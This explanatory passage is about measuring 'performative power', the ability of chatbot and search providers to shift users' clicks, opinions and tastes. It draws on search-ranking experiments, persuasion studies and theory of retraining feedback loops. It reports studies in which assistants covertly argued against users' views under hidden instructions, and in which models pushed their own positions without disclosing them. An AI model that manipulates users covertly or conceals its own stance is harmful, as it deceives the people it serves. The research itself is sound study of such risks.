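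Adding actions to the action set can raise *P* but never lower it. If the set includes a model that the company trained to manipulate people, *P* may be large because of something the company is unlikely to do. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore used modest changes, such as swapping two search results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an analyst can also measure the effect of something a company has already done. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the action set would contain only that update, and the reference would be the version it replaced.

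An experiment on persuasion shows how much a finding of power can depend on the reference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared a steered model, a non-steered model and a set of flip cards. On public policy, both models affected people more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the models. An analyst who uses the cards as the reference would conclude that the provider has some power over these people, while one who uses the non-steered model would have no clear evidence that steering adds any. The results also depended on the outcome measured. On financial questions, the steered model strengthened existing beliefs in more people than the non-steered one did, but the two did not differ significantly in how often people reversed a belief or committed money.

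The choice of distance determines which changes count as large. If someone's preference moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the absolute change is 0.02, but an analyst who counts how many people change sides would record a full change.

The definition treats an action as something the firm does at one point in time and doesn't fix how long to wait before measuring the result. In experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers asked them to choose right after the conversation, so the shift might have been short-lived. They then ran a month-long study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day. *Causal Inference out of Control* (2023) treats time more formally. It models how a platform and its users affect each other from one period to the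 next, because past consumption influences both what people consume later and what the platform does later.

With a chatbot, a long horizon may also include several retraining rounds. The analyst then has to decide whether *z_f*(*u*) describes three months with one unchanged model or three months in which the company keeps retraining it. Under the second definition, *z_f*(*u*) includes the effects of every later model trained on the changed data.

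### Behaviour and preferences

Most outcomes measured in this literature are behaviours, such as clicks or watch time. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that people click far less on the top search result when it is moved lower down the page. They attribute such effects to display biases, limited attention and trust in the search engine, so fewer clicks are weak evidence that people have come to want a different website. The same caution applies to the hearts in Meta's experiment.

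Anyone claiming that a model changes preferences therefore has to use a measure of preference as *z*. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what people do and what they want, and recommends asking separately about their considered preferences. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread the description they wrote in 2023 of how an AI should behave, said how far it still represented their preferences, and could then edit it. This measures change directly but can't show whether a chatbot caused it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) comes closer to what the definition requires, because people rated the same options before and after talking to different kinds of AI agent.

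The warmth measure in the table uses fixed pairs of answers for the same reason. Because the options stay the same, differences in choices can't simply reflect differences in the answers offered.

Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for measuring either kind of outcome. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalization changed what people did with an AI's help but detected no change in how they evaluated the AI, so a company that tracked only those evaluations would have missed the effect.

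### Learning and steering

A provider can improve its model's score by *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are, or by *steering*, which means changing the people who produce the data. Hardt and colleagues separate the two with a short identity. Let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that arise when model φ is in use. The *performative risk* PR(θ) is the loss that θ has on the data it brings about itself, so PR(θ) = R(θ, θ). For any φ,

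PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

This is always true because R(φ, θ) cancels out. If φ is the current model, the first term measures how well θ fits existing data, and the bracket measures how much θ's loss changes because people react to its release. Learning minimises only the first term, while steering minimises the sum.

Suppose 60% of users want a warmth of 0.3 and 40% want 0.7. The loss is the gap between the warmth a user wants and the warmth the model delivers. The company runs a dry model, at 0.3, and could replace it with a warm one, at 0.7. Users' tastes stay the same under the dry model, but if the company switches, those who wanted 0.3 get used to the warm one and want 0.6 after three months.

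| Model | Loss on existing data | Change caused by release | Loss after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (0.3) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Warm (0.7) | 0.24 | −0.18 | 0.06 |

A company that only learns will keep the dry model, which fits existing data better. The dry model is also performatively stable, since retraining on the data it produces selects it again. A company that steers will choose the warm model, because its users will adapt to it. The warm model serves users worse by the tastes they had before (0.24 against 0.16), but much better by the tastes they acquire. Whether they are better off depends on which tastes should count, and the loss function doesn't determine that.

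A company that only learns can also change people, because any new model it releases may do so, but it ignores this effect when it chooses the model.

Hardt and colleagues call the two strategies *ex-ante* and *ex-post* optimization, and they count A/B testing as ex-post. A company that uses A/B tests to decide what to release, as OpenAI does, can unintentionally select a model for its effect on users' tastes. Whether this happens depends partly on how long the test runs. In the warmth example, a two-day test would probably favour the dry model because users' tastes would hardly have changed, whereas a three-month test would favour the warm one.

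The formulas use prediction error, but Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction also applies to other objectives. A provider could raise its average rating by giving people what they already like or by getting them to like what it already offers.

### How much can steering gain?

If *P* is small, steering can't gain much. Let θ_learn be the model that fits data from some earlier model φ best, and θ_steer the model with the lowest possible performative risk. Hardt and colleagues proved that

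PR(θ_learn) ≤ PR(θ_steer) + 4·*L*·*P*.

*L* measures how sensitive the loss is to the data. If a data point moves by a distance *d*, a fixed model's loss on that point changes by at most *L*·*d*. In the warmth example, *L* = 1 because the loss can't change by more than the user's preference does.

The proof uses the *Wasserstein-1 distance* between two distributions, which is the smallest average distance people would have to move to turn one into the other, regardless of who ends up where.

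1. Releasing a model moves each user from *z*(*u*) to *z_f*(*u*), and the average movement is at most *P*. This is one way of turning the current distribution into the new one, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between them, which is the cheapest way, is also at most *P*.
2. The distributions under any two models the provider could release are at most 2*P* apart, since one can go from the first to the current distribution and from there to the second.
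3. If two distributions are at most 2*P* apart, the average loss of a fixed model differs between them by at most 2·*L*·*P*.
4. So PR(θ_learn) is at most R(φ, θ_learn) + 2·*L*·*P*. Because θ_learn fits the data from φ best, R(φ, θ_learn) is no larger than R(φ, θ_steer), which in turn is at most PR(θ_steer) + 2·*L*·*P*. Adding the two allowances gives 4·*L*·*P*.

Hardt and colleagues allow the training data to come from any past model. If the data come from the current model, the distances in the last step are at most *P* instead of 2*P*, and the same argument gives 2·*L*·*P*.

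Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and *L* = 1. If *P* = 0.01, fitting existing data gives a loss at most 0.04 higher than the best steering strategy. A provider that could reach a loss of 0.10 by steering would reach 0.14 or lower by ordinary training, and might not think steering worth the effort. The maximum gap rises to 0.20 at *P* = 0.05 and to 1 at *P* = 0.25, where the bound is uninformative because two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

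A large sensitivity *L* makes the bound much weaker. Meta trained its reward model to minimise a penalty. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance of a heart, the penalty is about 6.9 if the user gives one and almost 0 otherwise. If the distance between a heart and no heart is 1, *L* is therefore at least 6.9. With *P* = 0.01, the allowance is then about 0.28, instead of the 0.04 it would be with *L* = 1.

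The bound can also be far from the true gain, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge. In the warmth example, releasing the warm model moves 60% of users by 0.3, so *P* = 0.18. The general bound is 0.72 and the version for current data is 0.36, but steering gains only 0.10. A large *P* therefore doesn't mean that steering gains the provider much, because it may move people a long way without making them any easier to serve.

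Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm with no performative power to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price. A firm without this power has to optimise for existing conditions, while a firm with some power may gain by changing them.

Applying this to a real chatbot would be difficult. The proof requires *P* to cover every model the provider could train and everything the loss depends on, including prompts, answers and ratings. Finding that five candidate models have a small effect on warmth is not enough, because an experiment with a few models gives only a lower bound on *P*, and the argument needs an upper bound. Experiments can show that a provider has power, but it is much harder to show that the provider has too little power for steering to matter.

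### What the average leaves out

*P* is an average of distances, so it doesn't measure direction. Suppose half of users are at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and half are at 0.7. The table shows three things a provider might do to them. The last column gives a simple measure of diversity, the average gap between two randomly chosen users.

| Change | New positions | Average movement | Wasserstein-1 distance | Average gap between users |
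|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Everyone moves to the middle | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The halves move apart | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The halves swap places | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

Moving everyone to the middle removes all differences, and moving the halves apart doubles them, but the average movement is 0.2 in both cases. It is also 0.2 if everyone moves up by 0.2, which leaves the differences unchanged. Swapping the halves produces the largest average movement of these changes but leaves the preference distribution the same. Although every person has changed their mind, a reward model trained on their pooled, anonymous choices would come out the same as before.

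The first step of the proof shows that the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new distributions is at most *P*, so a provider with little performative power can't change the distribution much. A provider can still have a lot of performative power when it can barely change the distribution, as the swap shows. The Wasserstein-1 distance doesn't distinguish homogenization from polarization either.

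Testing whether a model makes people more alike requires a measure of diversity alongside *P*. *P* does limit how much such a measure can change. The gap between two people can change by at most the sum of the distances they move, so the average gap can change by at most 2*P*. With *P* = 0.05, an average gap of 0.2 could fall no lower than 0.1 and rise no higher than 0.3.

An analyst also has to report the diversity measure for each action separately. If a provider could take any of the three actions in the table, *P* would be 0.4, which is the average movement from the swap. The swap doesn't affect diversity, and the action that eliminates diversity causes only half as much average movement. An analyst who looked only at the action with the largest movement would miss the loss of diversity.

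An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. *P* is 0.01 if everyone moves by 0.01, and also if 1% of users move across the entire scale while nobody else moves. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, if a group makes up a fraction α of the population, the provider's power over the whole population is at least α times its power over the group. So a value of 0.02 for all users is compatible with a value of 0.4 for a group that makes up 5% of them. This is a reason to measure *P* separately for groups such as teenagers or people who use a chatbot for companionship.

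### Comparison with market power

Economists have older measures of a firm's power, such as the *Lerner index*, which is the gap between a product's price and its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), divided by the price. If a subscription costs $20 a month and serving one more subscriber costs $15, the index is 0.25. For a free chatbot the price is zero, so the index is undefined. Even for a paid one, it doesn't measure the company's ability to change what its subscribers believe or want. The index also compares the actual price with the price under perfect competition. Hardt and colleagues quote the economist Jacques Crémer as saying "We have lost the competitive benchmark," and it is unclear what the competitive price would be for a digital platform.

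*Market share* is the fraction of customers who use a firm. Regulators often combine shares into the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of their squares, so three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Hardt and colleagues object that a large share indicates power only if customers are slow to switch, whereas opening an account on a platform is usually free and easy. Shares based on accounts also count people who never log in. Calculating a share also requires defining the market first, such as deciding whether chatbots compete with search engines or with friends and doctors.

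*P* doesn't require a regulator to identify a provider's competitors, because it measures what happens to people. Even if the regulator overlooks a competitor, some users will switch to it when their provider makes an unwelcome change, which affects their outcomes and therefore *P*. In simplified models, Hardt and colleagues also found that competition lowers performative power and that the ability to personalize raises it.

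A provider's power also depends on its reach. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that, under suitable independence assumptions, a search engine's overall power over visits to a website is its effect on its own users multiplied by the share of visits that pass through it. By the same reasoning, if people make 30% of decisions of some kind with an assistant's help, and its provider can shift those decisions by 0.2 on average, the provider's power over all such decisions is 0.06. A provider involved in 90% of them that can shift them by only 0.01 has less power, 0.009, despite having three times the market share.

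Because the measure is so flexible, its values can't always be compared. A market share of 40% means roughly the same thing for two firms in the same market, but a *P* of 0.1 for warmth is not comparable to a *P* of 0.1 for political opinions. The company could also propose a narrow action set and its critics a wide one, and both could calculate *P* correctly. They would then also dispute which inputs to use, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accept that the measure's legal relevance depends on that choice.

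### Power and harm

Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as "potential for harm to users" and suggest that regulators use it to find situations that deserve a closer look. They also insist that power and harm are distinct, and that showing that power leads to harm takes further argument. For example, a good maths tutor has a lot of power over pupils' test scores. A chatbot that corrected a common medical misconception would also have a large *P*, if the outcome was people's beliefs about that condition.

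According to Hardt and colleagues, *P* can track harm if the outcome covers the things that matter to people, the distance reflects their welfare, and the action set contains what the firm actually does. They give an example that meets these conditions. A firm accepts applicants whose score reaches a threshold. Applicants can raise their scores, and the effort this takes equals the increase, so the distance they move also measures the burden on them. They will put in up to 0.2 of effort to be accepted. The firm wants people whose original score is at least 0.5. If it sets the threshold at 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.3 or above can reach it, and the firm accepts people it doesn't want. If it steers, it sets the threshold at 0.7, and only the people it wants are accepted. But someone who started at 0.5 has to put in 0.2 of effort for an acceptance worth 0.2, and so is no better off.

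For a chatbot, the size of an effect is harder to link to its harm, because a change in someone's taste or opinion has no obvious price. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes a matrix that rates a model's performative strength separately from the severity of its impact, which distinguishes strong but harmless effects from weak but dangerous ones.

A low *P* doesn't rule out harm either. The harm may not be part of the measured outcome, as with a loss of privacy, or it may have already happened. *P* compares each action with the current model, so if users have become dependent on that model and no available alternative would change this, *P* for dependence is zero. An analyst who suspects this needs a different baseline, such as what the same people would be like if they had never used the assistant.

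## How has performative power been measured, and what is known for chatbots?

Researchers have measured performative power mainly in web search, where the provider can reorder results and the outcome measured is clicks. Chatbots are harder to study because a provider's most important action is to release a retrained model, which outside researchers can't do. Experiments on persuasion still give some lower bounds on chatbot providers' performative power.

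### Swapping two items

Hardt and colleagues proposed the *discrete display design*, which uses existing studies of display position to derive lower bounds on *P*. Suppose a platform scores the items it could show each viewer and puts the two highest-scoring items in two slots, the first more noticeable than the second. The action set contains all changes to the scores no larger than the widest gap between any viewer's top two scores. One of these actions swaps the two items for every viewer at once, so *P* is at least as large as the effect of this swap.

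The outcome for each viewer is a list of probabilities, one for each item and one for picking nothing. The distance adds up the absolute changes in these probabilities. If the swap lowers a viewer's chance of picking the original first item from 50% to 30% and raises the other item's chance from 20% to 40%, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Studies of position usually report something simpler, the average change for the item that started in first place. This is enough for a lower bound, because

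*P* ≥ average distance ≥ average absolute change for the first item ≥ |average change for the first item|.

The middle step ignores changes to the other items, and the last step lets increases for some viewers cancel decreases for others. Both can only make the number smaller. The bound is quite conservative. The probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the first item loses must go to another item or to "nothing", which makes the distance at least twice the first item's change.

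Hardt and colleagues applied this to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. The search engine ordered ads by a score, so the two researchers could compare ads that narrowly won the top slot with ads that narrowly missed it. Ads in the second slot got 0.0233 clicks per impression (one appearance of an ad), and the top slot added 0.0048, an increase of 21%. Treating every search as a separate viewer gives *P* ≥ 0.0048.

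### Powermeter and the Google Shopping case

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival comparison sites down the page, often by several places, and shown its own service in prominent boxes. The EU's General Court dismissed Google's challenge, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. A central question was how many clicks such changes redirect. The Commission analysed data on this, but Google objected to its methods.

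Mendler-Dünner and colleagues built Powermeter, a Chrome extension, to measure the effect without Google's cooperation. When a participant searches, the extension hides the results page, applies one of seven arrangements at random, and then shows the page, all in about 40 milliseconds. One arrangement leaves the page unchanged. Three swap a pair of the top three results, one hides shopping boxes, one hides shopping boxes and top ads, and one hides both and also swaps the first two results. If the participant repeats a search, the extension keeps the same arrangement so that reloading the page doesn't reveal the experiment.

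From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people used the extension while making about 57,000 everyday searches. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and clicks for which the extension couldn't reliably identify the items on the page. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when swapped with the second result. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report the relative drop in clicks as 42% in their summary and 44% in their detailed results.

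| Change to the Google page | Searches | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|---|
| Down one place | All | 42–44% |
| Down two places | All | More than 50% |
| Shopping box added | Those with a shopping box | 23% |
| Ads and box added | Those with a shopping box | 44% |
| Down one place, box added | Those with a shopping box | 53% |
| Down one place, ads and box added | Those with a shopping box | 66% |

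If the outcome is whether someone clicks the result that Google ranks first, the one-place swap shows that *P* is at least 0.19. The two-place swap raises the bound to 0.27.

The estimates for ads and shopping boxes are less certain. Shopping boxes normally appeared in only 3.2% of cases, or roughly 1,500 clicks spread over several arrangements. The extension also can't add anything to a page, so the researchers hid the ads and boxes and used the resulting page as the baseline.

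To connect these results to the antitrust case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues considered a hypothetical comparison site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. If Google can remove 66% of clicks from the first result, and a fifth less from the second, it can redirect about 0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 30% of the site's traffic. The 80% is realistic, since the Commission reported shares of up to 82% for European comparison sites in its decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

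Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. If an algorithm had ranked results by clicks alone, the clicks would therefore have supported almost any of the orders tested, so the researchers call these orders close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, because Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than its usual second or third result did when moved there.

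On Bing, the researchers tested only the one-place swap. The effect seemed larger than on Google, but the estimate comes from about 600 searches and is very uncertain. They suggest a possible reason for the larger effect, which is that Bing's pages may have more ads and special results between the ordinary ones.

The researchers invited people they trusted, either personally or by email, so the participants may not represent search users in general. Reassuringly, the Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK. The design also assumes that rearranging one page doesn't affect what people do on the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small for this reason, and early testers didn't seem to notice them. An experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation had ended after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality.

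### AI answers above the search results

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a similar extension to study AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places on some results pages. They followed 1,065 people in the United States for up to two weeks. One randomly chosen group used Google as usual, while for another group the extension removed the summaries and moved the remaining results up to fill the space.

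Google generated a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on ordinary results an average of 0.38 times when they saw the summary and 0.61 times when the extension hid it. The two groups behaved similarly on other searches, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. The paper reports a 38% reduction in clicks, while a later ProMarket article by Agarwal and Sen gives 39.8%. Users in the two groups rated their search experience about equally.

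The experiment implies that *P* for clicks per search is at least 0.23 on searches with a summary, or about 0.10 across all searches (0.42 × 0.23). A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational interface, for every search. Those who stayed in the experiment clicked through to other websites even less, but many dropped out or installed other extensions to get around the change, so this result is only suggestive.

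As with Powermeter, these are effects on clicks and not on what people want.

### Lower bounds for chatbots

No published study appears to have calculated performative power for a chatbot provider, but some experiments have collected the kind of data needed to do so. In *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a US start-up randomly assigned 282 users of its travel-planning chatbot to one of three versions: one instructed to be enthusiastic, one instructed to be neutral, and one given no instruction about tone. Users of the enthusiastic version wrote longer prompts, so changing one instruction altered the data that a later model could learn from, at least in this small sample.

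Most experiments report only an average effect, in which opposite changes cancel out. That is still useful because

|average change| ≤ average |change| ≤ *P*.

Suppose a chatbot changes four people's support for a policy by +0.3, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. The average change is 0.1, but the average size of the changes, ignoring sign, is 0.2, so *P* is at least 0.2. An experiment that measured only the average effect would give a lower bound on *P* of 0.1, which is correct but weak.

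The difference is greatest when a chatbot pushes people in different directions. If it argues against everyone's existing opinion, supporters and opponents may move equally far and leave average support unchanged. Researchers can avoid this cancellation by counting each person's movement as positive when it goes in the direction the chatbot argued for and negative when it goes the other way. The average of these signed movements can't exceed the average distance, so it is still a lower bound.

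In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured a chatbot's effects on 3,160 registered voters from three US states, using a platform they had built. Everyone used an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

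This comes closer to the definition of *P* than most persuasion research does, because the control group used the same product without the instruction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on shorter interactions, with 6,923 people. The AI systems argued for positions on UK policy or asked for donations to Save the Children, while the control group talked to ChatGPT about something non-political. The table gives effects on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

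| Study | What the AI did | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly for eight weeks | Support for $1,500 a month in basic income | 0.01 (−0.016 to 0.037) |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly once | Same | 0.21 (0.169 to 0.249) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued openly once | Agreement with a policy, just afterwards | 0.139 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued openly once | Agreement with a policy, 5–10 months later | 0.019 (0.004 to 0.033) |
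| Hackenburg and colleagues | Asked for a donation | Share of a £1 bonus donated | 0.213 (0.166 to 0.260) |

The bottom of the interval gives a cautious lower bound, which is 0.169 for the open conversation about basic income. The interval for covert persuasion includes zero, so this outcome doesn't establish that the provider had any power. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about three or four points or more on that yes-or-no measure. A more sensitive index of three questions did show a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1% of the answer scale.

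The size of the overt result also depends on how the outcome is measured. Velez and colleagues found that the share of people who supported the policy changed by 21 percentage points, but the average movement on the five-point index was 0.49 points, or about 12% of the scale. Some people needed to move only a short distance on the index to cross from neutral to support.

The time since the conversation matters even more. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, the effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. These are the effects of a single conversation. A provider that talks to the same people every week might maintain a larger effect, though the covert experiment gives little support for that, since its weekly surveys showed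 no clear growth over time.

Neither study tested everything a provider could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions and told it to be restrained, whereas a provider could train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness closely tracked the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. When they limited the AI to human message length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. A provider could therefore make its model more or less persuasive through an ordinary choice such as answer length.

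Training on users' ratings might work against overt persuasion. Velez and colleagues generated overt and covert replies to the same opening messages and scored both with an open-source reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. If real users would rate the replies similarly, a provider that trains on their feedback would tend to suppress the overt style, which changes the most minds.

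### How many people does it reach?

In a survey experiment, everyone in the treatment group has the persuasive conversation, but a provider's power over all its users also depends on how many would have one in ordinary use. If 5% of users do and the conversation moves them by 0.21, the average over all users is 0.05 × 0.21 ≈ 0.01, assuming nobody else changes. In a population of 100 million, that would still be a net change of opinion for one million people.

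The 5% is only an illustration. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections or voting came up in 0.51%, and requests for a voting recommendation in 0.01%. These figures count conversations rather than people. If each conversation independently had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, about 40% of people would have discussed them at least once after 100 conversations. The real proportion is probably lower because some people talk about politics often and others never do.

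Multiplying an experimental effect by the share of users exposed can also greatly overestimate the real effect if the real contact is weaker than the experimental one. In the covert experiment, 60% of the treated users had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. Multiplying 0.60 by the overt effect of 21 points gives a predicted change of nearly 13 points, but the measured change was 1. The covert messages were short and appeared in conversations about something else. Their median length was 54 words per conversation about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

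Reaching even the 60% took some effort. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the platform for everyone. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as users with few, but they didn't change more. Treated users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a provider that tried to increase its reach might lose some of the people it wanted to influence.

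### Steering in real conversations

In the persuasion experiments, researchers tell a chatbot in which direction to persuade people. Records of ordinary use can show how often chatbots direct conversations without such instructions. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories that 300 users had obtained from OpenAI under European data-protection law. The histories contain about 825,000 turns, each a prompt and a reply, from December 2022 to January 2026.

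In 18.3% of turns, participants followed a direction that ChatGPT had proposed, and in 24.6% they ignored one. ChatGPT proposed nothing in the remaining turns. When it did make a proposal, participants followed it about 43% of the time. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one proposal rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a noticeable increase after the release of GPT-4o.

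We can't infer *P*, or even a lower bound on it, from these numbers, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without the suggestions. Someone who accepts an offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list may have been about to ask for one. Longer conversations also have more chances to include an accepted suggestion. The participants were committed users, with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. A provider could get a causal estimate by removing the suggestions for a random group of users and comparing what they go on to ask about with what other users ask about.

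In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious influence by searching 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for exchanges that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found that these exchanges had become more common over time. This study, too, measured a potential effect without a comparison group.

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six language models directly on 220 contested questions, on subjects from student debt to software design. To find each model's own position, they forced it to choose a side. They then asked for advice twice, posing as a user who leaned first one way and then the other, and compared the answers. If both answers favour the same side, the model is promoting its own position. If each answer favours the user's side, the model is following the user.

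On public policy, three models mostly followed the user, one pushed its own view, and two usually gave no verdict. All six could argue either side when the researchers asked, so the differences in advice come from how developers trained the models, not from what they can do. In hypothetical cases, 46% of replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position when the model had chosen the other side, compared with 16% when it had chosen the same side. Of all the critical replies, 85% did not disclose that the model had its own view.

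The study measured answers, not their effects on people, so it provides no evidence about the size of *P*. It does help in interpreting average effects. A model that promotes the same view to all its users would shift average opinion if it had an effect. But a model that agrees with each user may strengthen opinions on both sides, which an experiment that reported only the average would miss.

### Why pooling breaks the usual experiment

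The discrete display design and nearly all the experiments above assume *no interference*, which means that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. This is reasonable for Powermeter because its 85 participants were such a small share of Google's users that their clicks could hardly have changed anyone else's results.

Pooled feedback violates the assumption over longer periods. When a provider retrains on everyone's data, ratings from people who received a new model help shape the next model for everyone, including the control group. Suppose all users want a warmth of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the current model delivers. The provider gives half of them a warmer model, at 0.60. Every three months, people's tastes move a quarter of the way towards the model they have been using, and the provider then sets the next model's warmth to the average taste in its training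 data. The table compares a provider that pools the two groups' data with one that retrains each group's model separately.

| Time | Treated users, pooled | Control users, pooled | Difference, pooled | Difference, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 6 months | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| After many rounds | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 | 0.050 |

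With pooling, the treated users' new taste reaches the control users through the shared model, so both groups change permanently and the difference between them disappears. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the effect wore off. If the provider had given the warmer model to everyone, all users would have moved to 0.45 and stayed there.

The problem with a small test is that it can't measure what happens when a whole population changes and the next model learns from that change. If only 1% of users get the warmer model, their changed tastes barely affect the next round of training, so the control group is almost unaffected. But the retrained model then returns to about 0.40 and draws the treated users back with it. The test still correctly measures how people respond to the model for the first three months.

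Large companies consider interference in their trials, but usually between people. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports retail experiments with up to 13 million subjects each and says that some users' treatment might affect others. It adds that most of the trials were short and that the AI worked mainly in the background, which limited how far awareness of it could spread. Neither point would protect a longer trial from interference if data from treated and control users trained the same model.

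### Experiments that include the loop

To measure the loop, a provider could divide its users into cohorts, keeping friends and colleagues together where possible because they may share answers. It would release one starting model to a random half of the cohorts and a different one to the other half, then retrain each cohort's model only on that cohort's data for several rounds. At the end, all users would choose between the same pairs of answers.

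Some additional cohorts could use each starting model without retraining it. If the gap between the two halves is 0.05 with retraining and 0.02 without it, retraining accounts for 0.03 of the effect. Without these cohorts, the provider would know the total effect but not how much of it came from retraining.

This design is limited by its sample size, which is now the number of cohorts. A million people who share one model provide only one observation of where retraining leads. Two cohorts on each side can be divided in six ways, so even the most extreme result could occur by chance one time in six. Four on each side can be divided in 70 ways, which lowers that chance to one in 70. Running eight versions of a large model would be expensive, but a provider could reduce the cost by sharing most of the weights and training only a small set separately for each cohort.

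A *staggered release* fits more easily into what companies already do. The provider would release an update to different regions in random order, perhaps one a week, and compare regions that have it with regions still waiting. This is better than comparing all users before and after an update, because news, seasons and new users can also change what people ask for. The provider would have to keep each region's ratings out of the training data for regions still waiting, or the interference would return. The comparison also ends when the last region gets the update, so it could miss slow changes in preferences.

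Random order matters because the mix of users can change from day to day. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes a *Washington Post* trial of AI answers in the newspaper's own search, where the share of readers who got the AI version varied with the day they entered. The analysis therefore has to assume that readers who entered on the same day were comparable after adjusting for their earlier behaviour.

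A cheaper approach would measure the two halves of the loop separately. An ordinary A/B test measures how a model changes its users. The provider could then train one new model on data from the treated group and another on data from the control group, without releasing either, and compare them to see how changed users change the model. Together, the results would give a rough forecast of later rounds, provided people respond to future models much as they did to the first.

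Detecting a small effect requires a large sample in any of these designs. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) derives the number of observations needed to detect performativity and shows that it becomes prohibitive as the difference between two actions shrinks. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, reliably detecting a one-point change takes roughly 40,000 people per group by standard formulas, compared with fewer than 100 for a 21-point change. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can easily run the larger test, but university researchers usually can't, and they also lack access to the retraining process. They could build a platform like the one Velez and colleagues used, run an open-weight model on it and retrain that model for each cohort, but with a few thousand participants they could detect only fairly strong feedback loops.

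## Does repeated retraining amplify the model's own influence or wash it out?

A trial with separate cohorts can follow a feedback loop for a few retraining rounds. Researchers rely on theory for the longer run, and two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions. Hardt proves that retraining can converge on what people value independently of the model, even if the deployed model has nine times as much influence on their behaviour as those values do. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe a system in which an early advantage can grow until the model produces only one kind of output. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they assume that people's preferences include a part the model can't change.

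### When the data respond weakly

The oldest general result covers models with a weak influence. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved it in the paper that started the field, which is also called *Performative Prediction*. They consider a developer who, in every round, finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model induced. Whether this process settles down depends on three quantities:

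- The *sensitivity* ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance *d* apart, the data they induce are at most ε*d* apart in Wasserstein-1 distance.
- The *smoothness* *B* measures how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss, which determines how the developer adjusts the parameters. If a data point moves by *d*, the slope changes by at most *Bd*.
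- The *strong convexity* γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. In a steep-sided bowl, a given change in slope moves the lowest point only a little.

From any starting model, retraining converges to a single performatively stable point if

ρ = ε*B*/γ < 1.

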